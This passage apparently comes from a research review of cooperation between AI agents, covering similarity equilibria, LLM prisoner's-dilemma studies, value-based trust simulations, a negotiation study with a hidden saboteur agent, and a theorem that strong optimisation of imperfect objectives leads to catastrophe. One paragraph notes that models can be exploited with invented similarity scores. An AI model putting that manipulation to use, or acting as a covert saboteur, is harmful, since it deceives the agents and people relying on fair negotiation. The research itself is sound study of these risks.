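where R is the gap between a player's highest and lowest possible payoffs. The reason is that all the other players follow a change with probability bⁿ⁻¹, and when they don't, a player loses at most R compared with everyone changing together.

In the prisoner's dilemma, where R is 3, two players with a similarity b of 0.9 lose at most 0.3 points each compared with full cooperation. This bound is cautious, because full cooperation is the only similarity equilibrium in this game when b is above 0.5. With ten players and the same b, the bound allows a loss of up to 61% of R, so a small dissimilarity can matter much more in a large group. Some games have no similarity equilibrium when b is between 0 and 1.

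The same idea applies to the earlier example in which two systems can each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource. Ordinary selfish systems do so half the time and go to war in 25% of cases. In a similarity equilibrium, each makes the demand with probability

(1 − b) / (2 × (1 + b))

The chance of war falls to 2.8% when b is 0.5 and to 0.07% when b is 0.9. Thinking alike could therefore prevent many wars between selfish agents, if they reason about similarity this way before they commit.

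### Similar decisions are not similar values

Both players were prompted to maximise their own points, so these experiments don't measure the effect of similar values. Two copies of an egoist can make the same decisions and still want opposite outcomes. The agents who disagreed about how to stop the asteroid, by contrast, had identical values but reached different conclusions.

The two kinds of similarity can still lead to the same behaviour. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma values a point for the other player at s points of its own. A player that cooperates loses 1 point and the other player gains 2, so cooperating is worthwhile when 2s is greater than 1. This means s must be above 0.5, which is also the threshold for similar decision-making.

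Shared values and similarity lead to different choices if the other player moves first and you see that it has cooperated. If you value its points at 0.6 of your own, cooperating is still better, because it is worth 3.2 to you and defecting is worth 3. If you are selfish and were relying on similarity, you no longer have a reason to cooperate, because your choice can't be evidence about a decision you have already seen. Shared values are therefore a more reliable basis for peace, since they still work when one side acts first or when the two sides reason differently.

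Agents that rely on similarity also need an accurate measure of it. Kundu and colleagues told models that their similarity scores came from particular tests, such as moral dilemmas, personality questions or academic exams. The choice of test made little difference. Gemini and Claude Haiku 4.5 even cooperated based on scores said to come from coin tosses or dice rolls. DeepSeek and Gemma usually recognised those scores as noise, but still sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. An agent could therefore exploit such models by inventing a high score.

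When the researchers calculated real similarity scores from the models' answers, the results depended heavily on the test. The models agreed so little on academic questions that players gained only about 2% of what full cooperation would have added. With scores from moral dilemmas or personality questions, they gained about 72%. This is close to the overall result for mediation in CoopEval, but the comparison favours similarity because CoopEval averages over four games, and its models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, the only game in this study.

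When models judged their similarity by reading each other's answers and explanations, they tended to see themselves as highly similar, even where their answers to the academic questions often differed. This could encourage cooperation today, but a more careful model might notice the differences and stop cooperating.

### Do similar values build trust?

In *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust*, Sakamoto, Uchida and Ishiguro (2025) varied values directly by giving each simulated agent one main value, such as tradition, hedonism or concern for others. Pairs of agents talked about their hobbies or chose a home together, then rated how much they trusted each other and how close they felt.

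After the English conversations about housing, agents with the same value gave each other an average trust rating of 4.5, compared with 2.1 for agents with opposed values. Ratings in these conversations ranged from 1 to 5. The gap was smaller in Japanese, where the averages were 4.2 and 3.4. Agents that cared about other people or social norms also tended to receive more trust than those focused on personal success.

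This is some evidence that similar values make cooperation easier, but the agents only rated each other and never had to give anything up. They were also language models playing roles. Their training data includes many stories in which like-minded people get on well, so their ratings may reproduce that pattern without any real change in their tendency to cooperate.

Agents that correctly judge whom to trust can still fail to reach agreements. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate 20 different projects in a row. Any deal needed four votes, and one agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. Each negotiation had at least one deal that suited all four honest agents, so they could always have succeeded without the saboteur.

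In the main version, the honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest trust score in at least 82% of assessments by the fifth game. But showing agents their trust scores didn't significantly increase the number of deals, because they often rejected acceptable offers from agents they trusted to try to get better ones.

Agreement rose only when the prompt also explained how to use the scores. In a version with fewer hard bargainers, this raised Grok 4.1 Fast's agreement rate from 45.5% to 68.5%. Random scores with the same explanation produced no significant improvement, so the agents needed both useful scores and advice on how to act on them. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the saboteur well but gained less. If similar values mainly increase trust, they may do little to prevent breakdowns unless agents also change how they bargain.

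### Training agents to settle opposed values

Developers could also train agents to reach agreement when their values differ. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B by having it negotiate with a copy of itself. The two copies received opposed priorities, such as low cost and high quality, and had up to seven turns to settle a dilemma.

In one test case, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which an innocent person is in prison. One agent's goal is to protect the client's confidentiality, and the other's is to get justice for the prisoner. The trained model proposed guiding the client towards a voluntary confession, which serves both goals if the client agrees.

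During training, a second model scored each solution from 0 to 5 for how well it supported people's ability to understand, act and grow. Negotiations that ended without agreement scored zero. The agreement rate in test negotiations rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. Another model compared how well the final solutions resolved the conflict, and chose the trained model's over the original's 57% to 63% of the time, depending on how the models generated their text. A version trained on the same general objective without negotiation was worse at settling disputes than the original.

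These gains are modest, and Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement could mean the model compromises too soon. A model that has learned to accept any terms to avoid a breakdown might do badly against a partner that makes threats. The researchers also didn't test which part of the training caused the improvement.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have varied both how much two agents' values differ and how strongly the agents optimise. The studies described here vary the model, the rules, the reported similarity or the assigned value, but their agents only choose from a few actions or have a short conversation. The agents can't search a vast space of outcomes, which is where value fragility is supposed to appear.

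The closest result is a theorem about a single agent. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent optimising for an imperfect description of what people want will cause a catastrophe, unless that description contains an astronomical amount of information. An agent whose capability is limited enough can improve on present conditions even if the description contains little information. This supports the idea that the same error in values becomes more dangerous as optimisation gets stronger, but it doesn't show what two such agents would do to each other.

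An experiment could have two agents divide resources and choose how to use them from a menu of options. Researchers could lengthen the menu from ten options to a million, and separately vary how often and how sharply the agents disagree about the options. According to the earlier calculations, a longer menu should hardly matter if the agents disagree only slightly about every option. If they disagree sharply about a few, a longer menu is more likely to include one of those, and each agent should then lose much more when the other's preferred option is chosen. Researchers could check whether negotiations fail more often as this loss grows, or whether the agents divide the resources and leave each other alone.
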